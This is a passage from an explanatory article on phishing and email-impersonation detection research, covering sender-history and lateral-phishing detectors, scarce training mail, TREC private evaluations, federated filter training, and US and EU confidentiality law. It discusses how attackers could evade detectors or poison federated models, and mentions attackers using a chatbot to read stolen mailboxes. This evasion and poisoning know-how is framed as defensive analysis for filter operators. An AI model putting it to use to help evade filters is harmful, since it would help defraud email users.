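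An attacker can build a history by sending hundreds of harmless messages before the fraudulent one. Cidon and colleagues had never seen anyone use the same address to impersonate an employee more than 20 times, so this would add a lot of work. The detector is also less effective for new employees, who have no history, though one month of mail was enough for it to work well.

Sender history works against the defender when the attacker takes over a real account. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, studied this case, in which a hijacked employee account sends phishing to colleagues and other contacts. Their detector considers how many people receive a message, whether they usually receive mail together, and how popular the linked websites are. It compares the new set of recipients A with an earlier set B using Jaccard similarity:

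J(A, B) = (recipients in both sets) / (recipients in either set)

If an earlier message went to Bob, Carol and Dan, and a new one goes to Bob, Carol, Eve and Frank, two of the five people are in both sets and the similarity is 0.4. The detector uses the highest value among all messages employees sent in the previous month. A hijacker can look up the usual groups in the stolen mailbox, but most hijackers did not limit themselves to small groups. In the first three months of data, 95% of the hijacked accounts sent phishing to at least 25 people.

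Sending to fewer people would make the attack harder to detect but less profitable. On average, the hijackers reached 542 employees for each further account they took over. If every recipient were equally likely to be deceived, an attacker who wrote to only 24 employees from each account would need about 23 hijacked accounts to gain one more. Carefully chosen recipients and better messages would improve those odds, and the estimate of successful takeovers was deliberately low. Even so, the detector can be useful against someone who knows exactly how it works, because the easiest way to evade it reduces the attacker's income. Allagan and colleagues found a weaker defence for phishing pages, where a few easy changes were enough to evade detection.

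### How closed mail holds back defenders

Defenders are often the people who most need other organisations' mail. Fewer than one in 50,000 messages in Barracuda's data was an impersonation attack of the kind BEC-Guard is designed to detect. At that rate, a company with 50 employees who each receive 100 messages a day would see at most one such attack every ten days on average, and would need more than 27 years to collect 1,000 examples. Barracuda had more than 7,000 labelled examples because it could search the mail of 1,500 customers.

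Independent researchers have the same problem. Ho and colleagues mention an earlier study of three and a half years of mail at a single company, which included only two phishing attacks from hijacked accounts. The data were enough to test whether a detector raised too many false alarms, but not to learn how such attackers usually behave. Sun, Chong and Ochiai also say in *Federated Phish Bowl* (2021) that concern about confidential information in phishing messages limits what filters can learn.

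Restrictions on sharing also affect law-abiding people more than criminals. Emotet's operators copied private mail without permission, while a university researcher testing a defence against them may have to use messages from Enron. Releasing everyone's mail would be worse, so several projects have tried to let outsiders learn from mail they cannot read.

### Bringing the filter to the mail

TREC, the conference whose public collections many researchers still use, also tested filters on private mail from 2005 to 2007. Cormack and Lynam explain in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that few people will publish their mail, because doing so would also expose everyone who wrote to them. The organisers therefore asked participants to submit their filters, which the owners of the mail ran themselves. Participants received the results without seeing the messages.

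For the TREC spam track in 2005, three people provided 226,293 private messages. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) gives a total of 318,482 messages, including the public collection. Twelve groups submitted 44 filters, and the organisers added nine versions of well-known free filters.

To label one of the mailboxes, which belonged to a person known as X, the organisers started with the labels stored by X's own spam filter, including X's corrections. They ran other filters, rechecked every message on which a filter disagreed with the existing label, and repeated this until they found no more errors. In total, they found 421 spam messages labelled as ham and eight ham messages labelled as spam. Measured against the original labels, a filter that made no mistakes would have appeared to block about 4.5% of X's legitimate mail. An outsider who obtained the mailbox and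 relied on its original labels would have learned from the same errors.

The arrangement also barred participants' filters from using the network during the test, so they could not look up a sender's current reputation, although their developers could build in lists beforehand. This restriction made the experiment repeatable but left out evidence that working filters use. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes plans for a different test at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam. Filters would judge live mail for 24 hours and receive full delivery information, so developers could use almost any technique.

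The TREC mail also came from very few people. In 2006 the private collections held 61,143 messages from two of the three earlier contributors, and nine groups took part. In 2007, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, the only private collection again came from X, and twelve groups submitted filters. One person's mail over several years is useful for following changes in spam, but it is a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank receives.

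The same method could measure how much an attacker's success rate falls when the surrogate is trained on public mail instead of the provider's own. The provider could run the attacker's program on its own computers and publish only the success rates, so that nobody outside the provider would see the messages.

### Company partnerships and member feeds

The study by Ho and colleagues covered far more people. It used 113,083,695 messages that employees of 92 organisations had sent between April and October 2018. The organisations were Barracuda customers that used Microsoft's Office 365. They had given Barracuda permission, which they could withdraw at any time, to analyse their mailboxes for research on this type of attack. Barracuda stored the mail in encrypted form, and only its authorised employees could open it. Some of the researchers worked only at universities and did not see sensitive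 data, while the lead author had positions at both Barracuda and the University of California, Berkeley.

The researchers found 1,902 phishing messages from 154 hijacked accounts in 33 organisations. They had deliberately included 23 organisations with known incidents. They chose the other 69 at random, and ten of those had at least one incident in seven months. These counts probably omit attacks that reach only a few people and deceive all of them, because the researchers relied on users' reports and on detectors designed to notice large mailings.

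Every hijacker in the study also had access to a mailbox full of private correspondence, but only 7% of the attacks used targeted messages. Most relied on generic stories, such as a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. That was in 2018, when someone had to read the mail to make use of it. The EvilTokens service of 2026 let attackers have a chatbot read it for them, so more of them may now use the realistic data they steal.

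BEC-Guard's developers had a still larger collection of messages, 2.5 billion from two million mailboxes. Five researchers had access to it, and they deleted the messages they did not need for training. Such partnerships give the most realistic results, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments, and the company decides which questions researchers can study and when their access ends.

Members-only feeds cover many companies but only one kind of mail. The industry group APWG runs eCrimeX, which collects phishing reported by brands and security specialists. *From Chatbots to PhishBots* (2023) took 2,109 phishing messages from it but had to use the Enron corpus for legitimate ones. Such a feed helps defenders keep up with new attacks, but it does not address the shortage of legitimate mail. Its operator also has to choose members carefully, since a phisher with access could check whether a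 campaign had been discovered.

### Training without collecting the mail

In federated training, several organisations build a filter together without sending each other their mail. A central server distributes a model, each organisation trains it on its own messages, and the server combines the results. A common method, federated averaging, gives more weight to participants with more data:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

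Here wₖ is the set of weights from participant k, nₖ is the number of its training messages, and n is the total. Suppose a bank with 9,000 messages gives a word a weight of −2, and a school with 1,000 messages gives it +1. The shared weight is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −1.7. The school receives a filter that treats the word as strong evidence of legitimate mail, although its own messages were evidence of the opposite.

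In *Evaluation of Federated Learning in Phishing Email Detection*, Thapa, Tang and colleagues (2020) found that federated training did about as well as training on all the mail in one place when there were few organisations and the mail was evenly distributed. When they divided the same mail among ten organisations instead of two, one model's accuracy fell by 1.8%. When the distribution was very uneven, the results became highly unstable. The uneven case is more realistic, because real organisations differ widely in size and in the mail they receive.

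Results for text messages vary as well. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reviews one federated system for Vietnamese spam that matched or outperformed central training, another that had low accuracy, and a third that did better than its non-federated version after nine rounds. *AdaPhish* (2025) reports that federated models need a lot of computation to retrain and are slow to respond to new attacks. This weakens one of their advantages, because secrecy delays attackers for a useful period only if the filter changes quickly.

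A recent system applies the idea to phishing pages on phones. Dogan, Buyuktanir and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Effective Federated Learning-Based Defense System Against Phishing Attacks*, trained a small neural network on the source code of web pages and built it into an Android browser. The network had an accuracy of 86.02%, precision of 90.35% and recall of 80.64%, which implies that about half of the test pages were phishing and that it wrongly flagged almost 9% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, someone who opened 100 legitimate pages a day would get about nine false warnings. The researchers took their data from public sources such as PhishTank, so the experiment does not show how well the method would learn from private browsing.

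Federated training protects participants' mail by sending the model to them, usually as a complete copy. An attacker who joins can study this copy as researchers studied Chrome's classifier. The attacker can also return false results to poison the next version. Dogan and colleagues expect secure aggregation, which combines the participants' contributions without revealing any single one, to reduce this risk. But it also makes malicious contributions harder to detect, because the server cannot see them individually.

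Participants in Sun and colleagues' system exchange only a table of numbers that represents the meanings of words, and each keeps its own classifier. A dishonest participant would therefore not receive anyone else's complete filter, but the others would also benefit less from what each classifier had learned.

### Confidentiality law in the US and the EU

The law also limits what an operator may share. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer mail services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages. Exceptions include disclosure with the consent of the sender or a recipient, and disclosure needed to provide the service or protect the provider's property. The ban generally does not apply to an employer that runs mail only for its own staff. The federal Wiretap Act restricts intercepting messages in transit.

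In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to forbid anyone other than the users from intercepting, storing or monitoring communications without the users' consent, unless the law authorises it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to most mail, because names, addresses and the text can identify people. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may use only the data that purpose requires. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. This helps a provider justify running a filter, but does not automatically allow it to share the mail with a university.

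Consent rules affect partnerships. Barracuda's researchers report having permission from the customer organisations, not from each employee or the outsiders who had written to them. What is lawful for an American employer may need a different legal basis in Europe, where national laws also vary. Federated training avoids handing over the messages, but each participant still trains on personal mail and must be allowed to do so.

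### Testing a filter against several attackers

A filter should be tested under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Ho and colleagues trained their detector on mail from April to June 2018 and tested it on mail from July to October, including mail from 40 organisations that had contributed no training data. They updated it each month using only data available by then. They also counted all messages with the same sender and subject as one incident, so that a single attack with a hundred copies would not dominate the result. The detector found 96 of 110 known incidents. Only about a quarter of its alarms were correct, but it raised just over 300 false alarms in four months, few enough for most of the organisations to handle.

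Those figures describe attackers who were not trying to evade this detector. To find out what secrecy contributes, the operator should test the same filter against attackers with different levels of knowledge.

| What the simulated attacker has | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|
| Public text or old mail, and no feedback | A spammer who sends messages blindly |
| Recent mail from similar people, and no feedback | A former employee of a similar company |
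| Verdicts from test accounts | A spammer with accounts at the provider |
| Numerical scores | Someone who can read leaked headers |
| The actual training mail | An insider or a thief |
| The complete model | Anyone, if the filter runs on users' computers |

The description should include the number of queries. A mail provider could report one result for fewer than 100 test messages and another for an unlimited number, since companies that allow outside queries tend to choose one of these extremes. A hijacked account needs a separate test because it changes both what the filter sees about the sender and what the attacker knows. Each result should include the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks.

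Grosse and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming too much access, while Frederickson and colleagues defend testing the worst case. Reporting several levels meets both concerns, and it can also change which filter an operator should choose. Suppose that filter A stops 95% of attacks from people who know nothing about it, but only 20% from people who have the model. Filter B stops 85% and 75%. If attackers have the model for a share p of the time, the two filters stop equally many attacks when

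95(1 − p) + 20p = 85(1 − p) + 75p

This gives a p of about 0.15. Filter A is better only if its operator can keep the model from attackers at least 85% of the time, either by guarding it or by replacing it soon after each leak. An operator who had tested only the least informed attacker would have chosen A whatever the value of p.
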